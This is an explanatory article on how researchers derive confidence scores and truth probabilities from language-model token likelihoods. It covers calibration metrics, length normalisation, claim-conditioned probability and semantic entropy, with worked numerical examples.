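# From token likelihood to the probability that a claim is true in language models

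## What does a language model assign probabilities to, and what would a probability of truth be?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. People who ask a chatbot a question usually want to know the probability that its answer is true, which the model does not ordinarily produce. Researchers have developed several ways to get from the first kind of probability to the second, under names such as uncertainty quantification and hallucination detection. Each produces a confidence score, a number intended to rise with the chance that a claim is true. A truth probability is a confidence score that people can read literally, so that about 80% of the claims given 0.8 are true.

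### From tokens to strings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) describes the computation in three phases. First, an embedding turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates that vector, using the tokens before it. The vector after each layer is called a hidden state, and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, it consists of 3,584 numbers. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

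The softmax function converts logits, which can be of any size, into probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A setting called temperature divides the logits before this step. The leading token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2, while temperature 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

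Repeating the step gives a probability for a whole string, its likelihood. This is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed given everything before it. As Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, spell out, the product also needs a closing factor for the probability that the text stops there:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × P(end | x, y)

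Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model assigns probability 0.25 to "It's" as the first token, 0.9 to "Paris" after that, and 0.9 to ending the answer there. The likelihood of "It's Paris" is then 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.20.

Strictly, this is the probability of a sequence of tokens, not of characters, since the same characters can usually be split into tokens in several ways. The difference is occasionally drastic. Vieira and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "one" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "In the kingdom of the blind, the". When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability fell to 0.0000005, because the tokenizer normally keeps the space and the word together. The effect on scores for finished text is mostly small. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023),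 in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that ignoring the alternative splits changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for long, complex words.

What a model's probabilities describe depends on how it was trained. A base model has only been pretrained, which means adjusted to give high probability to each next token in an enormous body of existing text, so its distribution estimates what text tends to come next. Developers turn it into a post-trained model by training it further on examples of good responses and, usually, by reinforcement learning, which rewards individual outputs. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that such a reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best response, although developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained distribution.

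*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) follows the change through OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every stage of training. Each version drew outcomes from a requested distribution, and the experiment measured the total variation distance between the request and the result (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap). The distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The experiment tested sampling on request, not factual accuracy, but it is a reason not to assume that a finding about base models carries over to the chatbots people use.

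### The string, the meaning and the truth

People discussing a model's confidence often conflate three events: the model writes a particular string, the model gives an answer with a particular meaning, and that answer is true.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the question about the capital of France to separate wording from meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the likelihoods of all the strings that express it. If those three have likelihoods of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15, the model answers Paris with probability 0.85, although no single string has a likelihood above 0.50. Nobody can list every possible string, so researchers estimate the probability of each meaning by sampling answers, grouping them by meaning and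 counting the share in each group.

This sort of variation is normal. Liang and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, using three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, answers with the same meaning were worded differently on 59% to 67% of the questions. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because a model shown lettered options can answer with one token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that in free text the probability is spread over variants such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Good results on multiple-choice questions are therefore weak evidence about free text.

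Adding up the probabilities of strings that give the same answer does not yield the probability that the answer is true. If the same three likelihoods were assigned to "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model would also give that answer with probability 0.85, although the capital is Canberra. Wagner and Abend illustrate the point with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text will produce "heads" about as often as people write it in such contexts. A model rewarded for correct guesses should produce "heads" with probability 1, since no other policy is right more often. A model would match the coin at 60% if its training text consisted of faithful reports of the tosses, but most text is not a faithful record of events, partly because people leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models leaned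 towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

They conclude that a model should state the probabilities of events in its output, and that its token probabilities should not be used for this purpose. The distinction between token probabilities and probabilities of events is not enough to establish this, because two different events can have the same probability. Nakkiran and colleagues report that when base models give short answers, the probability of the most likely meaning tends to match how often that answer is right. Whether the two numbers agree has to be measured for a given model and kind of question.

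### Claims

Measuring a probability of truth requires something that can be true or false. *TriQua* (2026), a method for checking the factuality of generated text, looks for specific statements about the world that an outside fact-checker could in theory confirm or refute. Such a statement is a claim. One sentence can contain several, as in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." The place and year of birth are right, but the prize is wrong, since Curie's 1911 prize was for chemistry. A single verdict on the sentence would not show which claims are right. This problem grows with length. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%.

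Researchers therefore split long answers into claims, often by prompting a language model to do it. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which deals with answers drawn from retrieved documents, has the splitter separate joined statements whenever the parts could receive different verdicts, but keep dates, quantities and negations with the statements they qualify. Dates matter because the Curie sentence is false, yet separating its date produces two true claims, "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911". *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) also requires that a claim make sense to someone who has not seen the question, which rules out "She won it in 1911".

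These rules do not determine how many claims a sentence is split into. The sentence about Curie is half true if her birth counts as one claim, but two-thirds true if the place and year count separately. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that factuality scores shift with the number of claims in this way, so percentages from different splitters are not strictly comparable.

### Calibration and ranking

Any one claim about Curie is either true or false, so a probability of 0.8 gets its meaning from many claims. A score is calibrated if 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are true, and likewise at every other value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of predictions and is separate from accuracy.

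The definition also avoids the philosophical dispute over whether language models have credences, meaning degrees of belief in propositions, because one needs only the scores and the verdicts to check calibration. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that it is at least plausible that models have credences, that the evidence is inconclusive, and that current experiments may fail to track credences even if they exist.

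Three measures recur in the literature, and all can be computed from a small example. A model answers ten questions and gets seven right. A method scores five of the answers at 0.9, all of them correct, and the other five at 0.6, two of them correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score and measures the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of answers that are correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The gap is 0.1 in the upper bin (0.9 against 1.0) and 0.2 in the lower bin (0.6 against 0.4), so the ECE is 0.15.

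The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The five correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the two correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong answers at 0.6 contribute 0.36 each. The total is 1.45, so the average over ten answers is 0.145. A lower Brier score is better, and scoring every answer 0.5 would give 0.25.

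AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Seven correct and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 15 and ties in 6, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.857.

Here are the same ten answers under that method and two others:

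| Scores given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five correct answers; 0.6 for two correct and three wrong | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.857 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.500 |
| As in the first row, but divided by ten (0.09 and 0.06) | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.857 |

If seven of ten answers are right, giving each a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the three wrong ones. Dividing the original scores by ten preserves their order, and therefore the AUROC, but makes them far too low as probabilities. The Brier score is sensitive to both failures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a method can push its ECE towards zero just by predicting the overall accuracy for every answer, whereas the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true frequencies.

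ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable, because the calculation varies. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and count only the model's top option. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use ten bins of equal width and count all four options. Comparisons within one study are safer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models, in base and post-trained form, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With post-training and the usual chat format, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. The average ECE across the six models rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

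Much of the research does not measure calibration. Liang and colleagues counted 146 papers that test a method against the correctness of answers, and 81 of them report only ranking measures such as AUROC. A high AUROC is good evidence that a score separates right answers from wrong ones, but not that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration figures in developers' public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

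### Four families of method

Methods for producing a confidence score fall into four families. The first multiplies or averages the token probabilities of the answer. The second samples many answers to the same question and measures how much they agree in meaning, for instance by semantic entropy. In the third, called P(True), researchers ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. The fourth uses truth probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones.

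Which of these methods a person can use depends on their access to the model. Sampling can work from text alone, so anyone with a chatbot account can use it if they have the patience or money to ask the same question many times. Likelihoods and P(True) require token probabilities. Some commercial services withhold these, though Wagner and Abend note that repeated sampling can often approximate them. A truth probe requires the model's hidden states. In practice, getting them means running the model on one's own machines, which only the developer can do for closed commercial models.

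## Why is the likelihood of a sentence not the probability that it is true?

Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, assigns these likelihoods to the five answers it might give:

| Answer | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.05 |

The three strings that name Canberra have a total probability of 0.60, so the most likely meaning is right even though the most likely string is wrong. However, none of the five numbers can be the probability that a claim is true. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" make the same claim, so they must have the same probability of being true, yet one has three times the likelihood of the other.

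The likelihood of an answer depends on how many ways it can be worded, how long it is and, in a longer text, what else the model might have written about at that point. None of these factors affects whether the answer is true. Researchers have devised a correction for each, with mixed success.

### Competition between wordings

In the example, "Canberra" has a lower likelihood than "Sydney" because two other wordings of the same answer take up some of the probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible strings sum to one, so giving more to one wording leaves less for the rest. This matters in multiple-choice tests where researchers take the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. One such question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible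 option, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which is not listed, so "puddle" may get the highest likelihood of the options. Similarly, GPT-3 (a 2020 model from OpenAI) correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the other option read "U.S. of A."

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by asking how much the question raises the likelihood of an answer, instead of how high that likelihood is. They call the measure domain-conditional pointwise mutual information:

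PMI(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain) ]

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and x_domain is a short generic text that sets up the same kind of answer. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the generic text is just "because". In the Australian example, suppose the model gives "Sydney" a likelihood of 0.02 and "Canberra" 0.004 after "The answer is:" alone, since people write about Sydney more. Adding the question multiplies the likelihood of "Sydney" by 17.5 and that of "Canberra" by 75, so the correction picks Canberra. A ratio of 75 cannot be a probability. The correction helps to choose between answers, but it does not give the probability that the chosen one is true.

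Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Depending on the model, it had the best accuracy, or tied for the best, on 62% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, from 33% with plain likelihood to 58%. It lowered accuracy on the easier questions of ARC, another science test, from 74% to 63%. Many of the right answers to those questions are stock phrases, which are likely in any context, and the correction removes that advantage.

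A test of cause and effect was reversed to check whether competition between wordings was lowering the accuracy of plain likelihood. The original test compared the likelihoods of two causes after "The bar closed because". The reversed test compared the likelihood of one fixed sentence, "the bar closed", after each cause. Only one string gets a score, so wordings cannot compete. One example came out as predicted. As answers, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30 AM" had log-likelihoods of about −16 and −20, but the fixed sentence had a log-likelihood of about −12 after either one. The overall results are less clear. If competition had been lowering accuracy, reversing the questions should have raised it, but this happened for only four of the eight models. For the largest, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction reached 89.2% on the original questions, so some of the correction's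 gain probably has another source.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much harm the competition can do. Let A be the total probability of the listed options. All other strings together have probability 1 − A, so competing wordings cannot have more than that. They cannot have changed the model's choice if

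1 − A < P(top option) − P(runner-up)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could not close the gap of 0.20 even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle". In the Australian example, the options "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have a total probability, A, of 0.70. The remaining 0.30 is much larger than the gap of 0.05, so competition can change the outcome, as it does here.

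Listing the options in the prompt and including one or two solved examples is a simple way to raise A. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers of the post-trained models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. Across six models and three datasets, however, accuracy often did not rise with A. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the rank correlation between A and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both post-trained. For two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, it was −0.84. These two did best when the prompt contained only the question, perhaps because that is closest to the ordinary text they had learned to continue.

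Listing the MMLU options without the question raised A, the total probability on the options, from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised A by only 3 more percentage points but accuracy by 12 points. A high total therefore shows mainly that the model will answer in the expected format, and is weak evidence that it will pick the right option.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the mutual-information correction always helped when the prompt left out the answer options, but generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models, which do best when the prompt includes them. They note that the correction also has a theoretical weakness, because dividing by an answer's general likelihood penalises answers that fit many questions. This replaces competition between wordings of an answer with competition between the questions it fits.

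Competing wordings are not the only reason a sentence's likelihood can differ from the probability that it is true. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to make ten random choices and reply with only the result. When told to flip a fair coin, both models gave "heads" a probability above 0.99. When told to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.92 and DeepSeek-Chat gave it 0.59, instead of one in six. Both models could state the correct odds in conversation. "Heads" has hardly any competing wordings, yet its likelihood was far from the chance that a real coin lands heads. The replies were not factual errors, because a request to flip a coin has no correct answer.

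### The length penalty

Every additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number that is at most one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a likelihood of 0.35 and a fifty-token answer has a likelihood of 0.005, even though the longer answer may be just as true.

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean:

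P_norm(y | x) = [ P(y₁ | x) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]^(1/n)

Both answers then score 0.9. The formula is still in use, for instance in *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data. Its reciprocal, perplexity, is a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes length normalisation as an ad hoc solution, and the Australian example shows why. Counting each word as one token and leaving out the factor for ending the answer, the scores become:

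| Answer | Tokens | Likelihood | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra" | 4 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| "Sydney" | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "Canberra" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A correct answer now comes first, but only because it is the longest. The wrong answer "The capital is Sydney" would have had the same advantage. The scores sum to 1.71, so they are no longer probabilities. The three ways of naming Canberra also still have different scores.

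Averaging also hides a single low-probability token. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the one that states the fact has 0.1, the likelihood of the sentence is 0.08, but its length-normalised score is 0.88. A variant called TokenSAR addresses this by giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning.

It is not entirely clear why normalisation often improves accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it may approximate their correction. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, so the number of tokens in an answer roughly reflects how unlikely the answer is in general.

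Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured what normalisation does to the bias. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, translate texts, summarise news articles and solve maths problems, and fitted a straight line to the relation between length and uncertainty. With plain sequence probability, longer translations looked more uncertain. With perplexity and with average token entropy, they looked less uncertain, although the quality of the translations hardly depended on length. Normalisation had overcorrected. The proposed fix is to subtract the fitted line from the score:

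corrected uncertainty = u(y) − (α × length + β)

Here u(y) is the original score, and α and β come from the fit. The correction made plain sequence probability noticeably better at picking out bad translations but made no difference to it on the maths problems, where the method also has to add back the real relation between length and quality. Harder problems need longer solutions, which contain more mistakes, so a penalty for length is partly justified. *TokUR* (2025) likewise found that normalising log-likelihood lowered its AUROC on three sets of maths problems, and that length alone was a competitive predictor of wrong solutions. How much to correct for length therefore depends on the task, and a user has to know beforehand whether longer answers to that task are more often wrong.

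### A claim inside a longer text

A biography of several hundred words may contain dozens of claims, and its overall likelihood doesn't show which are false. Instead, each claim can be scored using only the words that express it. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes three simple scores of this kind. Let C be the positions of the claim's words, xⱼ the word at position j, and x₍<ⱼ₎ everything before it.

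Maximum probability is one minus the product of the words' probabilities:

MP(C) = 1 − ∏ P(xⱼ | x₍<ⱼ₎), over all j in C

Perplexity uses their average logarithm, and so normalises for length:

Perp(C) = exp( −(1/|C|) × Σ log P(xⱼ | x₍<ⱼ₎) ), over all j in C

Maximum token entropy looks at the alternatives as well as the chosen word. The entropy at one position is Hⱼ = −Σ P(w | x₍<ⱼ₎) log P(w | x₍<ⱼ₎), summed over every word w that could come next. It is zero if one word has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads out. The claim's score is the highest entropy at any of its positions:

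Ent(C) = max Hⱼ, over all j in C

Maximum probability, perplexity and maximum entropy all rise with uncertainty. Suppose a model writes "She studied painting" in a biography. It assigns "studied" a probability of 0.9 and "enjoyed" 0.1. At the next position, it assigns "painting" 0.4 and "art", "sculpture" and "abroad" 0.2 each. Ignoring the pronoun, maximum probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, perplexity is 1/√(0.9 × 0.4) = 1.67, and maximum entropy is 1.33 nats, the entropy at the position of "painting".

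Much of the 0.64 uncertainty has nothing to do with what the woman studied, even though it makes the claim look doubtful. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a distribution like this. The first is about which claim to make, since "abroad" would have begun a statement about where she studied. The second is about which words to use, since "art" would have conveyed much the same information as "painting". The third is about which fact to state, since "sculpture" would have named a different subject, and only this kind is a reason to suspect an error.

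### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to keep the uncertainty about the fact and discard the rest. It is the probability of a word's meaning, given that the model is making this type of claim:

CCP(xⱼ) = P(meaning of xⱼ | x₍<ⱼ₎, claim type)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(meaning and claim type | x₍<ⱼ₎) / P(claim type | x₍<ⱼ₎)

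Fadeeva and colleagues then assume that each meaning belongs to only one type of claim. If the next word means "painting", the claim must be about her field of study, so the numerator is simply the probability of the meaning. That is the sum of the probabilities of all words with the same meaning. The denominator is the sum of the probabilities of all words that would continue the same type of claim:

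CCP(xⱼ) = Σ P(words with the same meaning) / Σ P(words of the same claim type)

The method sorts the words with an entailment model, a small model that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. It replaces the chosen word with each of the ten most probable words at that position in turn, and the entailment model compares each result with the original. If the new version implies the original, the word has the same meaning and counts in both sums. If it contradicts the original, the word states a different fact of the same type and counts only in the denominator. If it does neither, the word belongs to another type of claim and counts in neither sum.

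The biography then gives:

| Word | Probability | Verdict | In numerator | In denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "painting" | 0.4 | chosen word | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "art" | 0.2 | same meaning | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "sculpture" | 0.2 | contradiction | – | 0.2 |
| "abroad" | 0.2 | neutral | – | – |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

So CCP is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, compared with a plain probability of 0.4.

For a whole claim, the method multiplies the CCPs of its words and subtracts the product from one. Function words such as "the" and "of" automatically get a CCP of 1. If "enjoyed" is neutral towards "studied", then "studied" also has a CCP of 1, and the claim's uncertainty is 0.25 instead of 0.64. Words without a contradicting alternative leave the product unchanged, so a claim isn't penalised for the length they add. The plain product did slightly better than a length-normalised one.

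The result depends on the entailment model's verdicts, which can be debatable. "She studied art" does not strictly imply "She studied painting", and if the verdict on "art" were neutral, CCP would be 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. "She studied sculpture" does not strictly contradict the claim either, since a person can study both, and a neutral verdict there would remove the only contradiction and raise CCP to 1. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the choice of entailment model mattered little, and one with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million. The amount of context mattered more. When they gave the entailment model everything in the sentence up to the word in question, instead of only the claim's words, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59 because the model classified too many alternatives as equivalent.

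### How well CCP detects false claims

Testing CCP requires a verdict on every claim. For English, Fadeeva and colleagues obtained these verdicts from the automatic version of *FActScore* (2023), a method for measuring the factual accuracy of long texts. FActScore splits a text into claims, which it calls atomic facts, and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The text's score is the share of claims that the source supports:

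f(y) = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims)

A biography with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.8. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers. This measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on open models, lists the measure's assumptions that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that all claims count equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Support is narrower than truth, since a true claim that is missing from the source counts as unsupported.

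Fadeeva and colleagues had seven models write biographies of famous people in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. GPT-4 split the texts into claims. The automatic version of FActScore handles only English, so people checked the claims in the other languages. The table gives each score's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one. P(True) is the method of asking the model whether the claim is true.

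| Model and language | CCP | Maximum probability | Perplexity | Maximum entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
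| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP has the highest AUROC in every row, usually by 0.04 to 0.07, so removing the irrelevant kinds of uncertainty helps. It is still a weak detector. At an AUROC of 0.66, a false claim looks more certain than a true one about a third of the time. CCP did worst on the two OpenAI models, where the interface returned only the five most probable alternatives at each position. Fadeeva and colleagues found with Vicuna that using five alternatives instead of ten lowers AUROC by about 0.02. They attribute the low figures for GPT-4 to the small number of false claims, about 15 in 200. Having so few false claims makes the estimate noisy, but does not by itself lower AUROC.

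Some of the weakness in the English results comes from errors in FActScore's verdicts, which served as the reference. On 100 Vicuna claims that people also checked, FActScore's verdict matched theirs 77% of the time. For example, FActScore rejected the correct claim that Werner Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute. People accepted about 70% of the 100 claims, so accepting every claim would have done nearly as well as FActScore. With the human verdicts as the reference, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for maximum entropy and 0.72 for FActScore, even though FActScore can consult Wikipedia. A hundred claims are too few to establish that CCP is the better fact-checker.

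Fadeeva and colleagues did not measure calibration. A CCP of 0.75 means that the model puts three-quarters of the relevant probability on the claim's meaning, not that three-quarters of claims with that score are true. If a model learned a falsehood from its training data and gives it a probability near 1, its CCP will also be near 1.

### Doing without the entailment model

A later test found that CCP had a similar advantage on newer models but was slow to compute. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) collected about 4,900 short answers from four open models in English, French, Spanish and German, with verdicts on 20,751 claims. CCP had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for the other methods. Computing it took 124% as long as generating the answers, whereas token entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.74, took 0.3% as long. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured only an 8% increase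 in running time on their own set-up, excluding the time needed to split texts into claims. When the threshold was set so that 80% of flagged claims were false, CCP caught only some of the false claims, less than a quarter.

Much the same team later proposed a replacement that needs no entailment model. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, start from the observation that contradicting alternatives tend to occur in the same surroundings. After "$1,", the tokens "699" and "499" can stand in for each other, and each makes a different claim about the price. Their method, KTC, counts which tokens most often appear directly before or after each token in Wikipedia. For the 24 most probable tokens at a position, it gives each pair a non-contradiction weight:

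w = 1 − (number of shared neighbours) / (number of neighbours compared)

If two tokens share three of their four most frequent neighbours, w is 0.25, which suggests a contradiction. If one token is the beginning of the other, w is 1, because the model can still add the rest at the next step.

The remaining steps turn these weights and the token probabilities into one number. Let A be the matrix of weights, D the diagonal matrix of its row sums, and Q the diagonal matrix of the tokens' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The method computes

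K = exp(−τ(D − A)), M = Q^(1/2) K Q^(1/2) / trace, KTC = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

where the trace is that of Q^(1/2) K Q^(1/2), the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M, and τ is a constant, usually 0.2 or 0.3. The matrix K links tokens that do not contradict each other, so that the last formula treats them almost as one option. If all 24 tokens contradict one another, K is the identity matrix and KTC equals the ordinary entropy of the token probabilities. If none do, KTC is close to zero however widely the probability is spread. As with CCP, the score is high only when the model divides its probability among incompatible facts.

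The Wikipedia rule is crude. Dentan and colleagues checked it on pairs of words. It should give high weights to synonyms and low weights to pairs such as "France" and "Germany". Synonyms averaged 0.86 and pairs of European countries averaged 0.48. But pairs of different animals averaged 0.83, so the rule would mostly miss a confusion between two species.

KTC's clearest advantage is speed. It adds under 6% to generation time on a CPU, while the versions of CCP with comparable results add at least 46% on a GPU. On 698 human-checked answers from 16 models, the best AUROC was 0.68 for KTC, 0.69 for CCP and 0.67 for token entropy. KTC did better among the claims it ranked as most doubtful. Averaged over the range where a method catches up to a fifth of the false claims, 78% of the claims KTC flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP.

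This advantage in precision may not generalize. Dentan and colleagues chose the best settings for both methods on those same 698 answers. On 4,673 further answers, judged by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two methods tied at 94% precision over that range, and CCP had the higher AUROC (0.77 versus 0.75).

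## How does sampling measure agreement in meaning?

Sampling methods are based on the idea that a model tends to repeat its answer when it has reliable information but gives a different one each time when it is guessing. These methods need a test of whether two answers agree, and many of their failures come from that test.

### Counting votes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used agreement between sampled answers to improve accuracy. In their method, self-consistency, the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. A program samples many responses and picks the most frequent final answer, whatever reasoning led to it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM 540B answered 56.5% correctly with greedy decoding and 74.4% with self-consistency over 40 samples per problem. Wang and colleagues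 hypothesise that correct reasoning, even when it takes different routes, leads to the same answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

Every response gets one vote. Weighting the votes by likelihood lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Weighting them by length-normalised likelihood gave 74.1%, about the same as an unweighted vote, because the normalised likelihoods of the responses were nearly equal.

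The share of responses that give the most common answer can serve as a confidence score. If 24 of 40 responses end in the answer 18, the score is 0.60. In free text, however, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" would count as different answers despite meaning the same thing. Wang and colleagues noted that their method could extend to open text with a good measure of whether two answers agree.

### Semantic entropy

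Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed such a measure and built a confidence score on it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers counted over meanings instead of strings. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing into meaning clusters.
3. Add up the probabilities within each cluster and compute the entropy of the totals.

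The second step treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other, a test called two-way entailment. "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris". The program therefore puts the question in front of both answers before passing them to an entailment model. It takes the answers one by one and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer joins a cluster if entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new one if it matches none.

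For a question x, the third step computes

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all strings s in cluster c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), over all clusters c

In the Australian example, the five strings have an entropy of 1.43 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The three strings that name Canberra form one cluster with a probability of 0.60, alongside Sydney with 0.35 and Melbourne with 0.05. The semantic entropy is

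−(0.60 log 0.60 + 0.35 log 0.35 + 0.05 log 0.05) = 0.82

The remaining 0.61 nats are uncertainty about how to word "Canberra".

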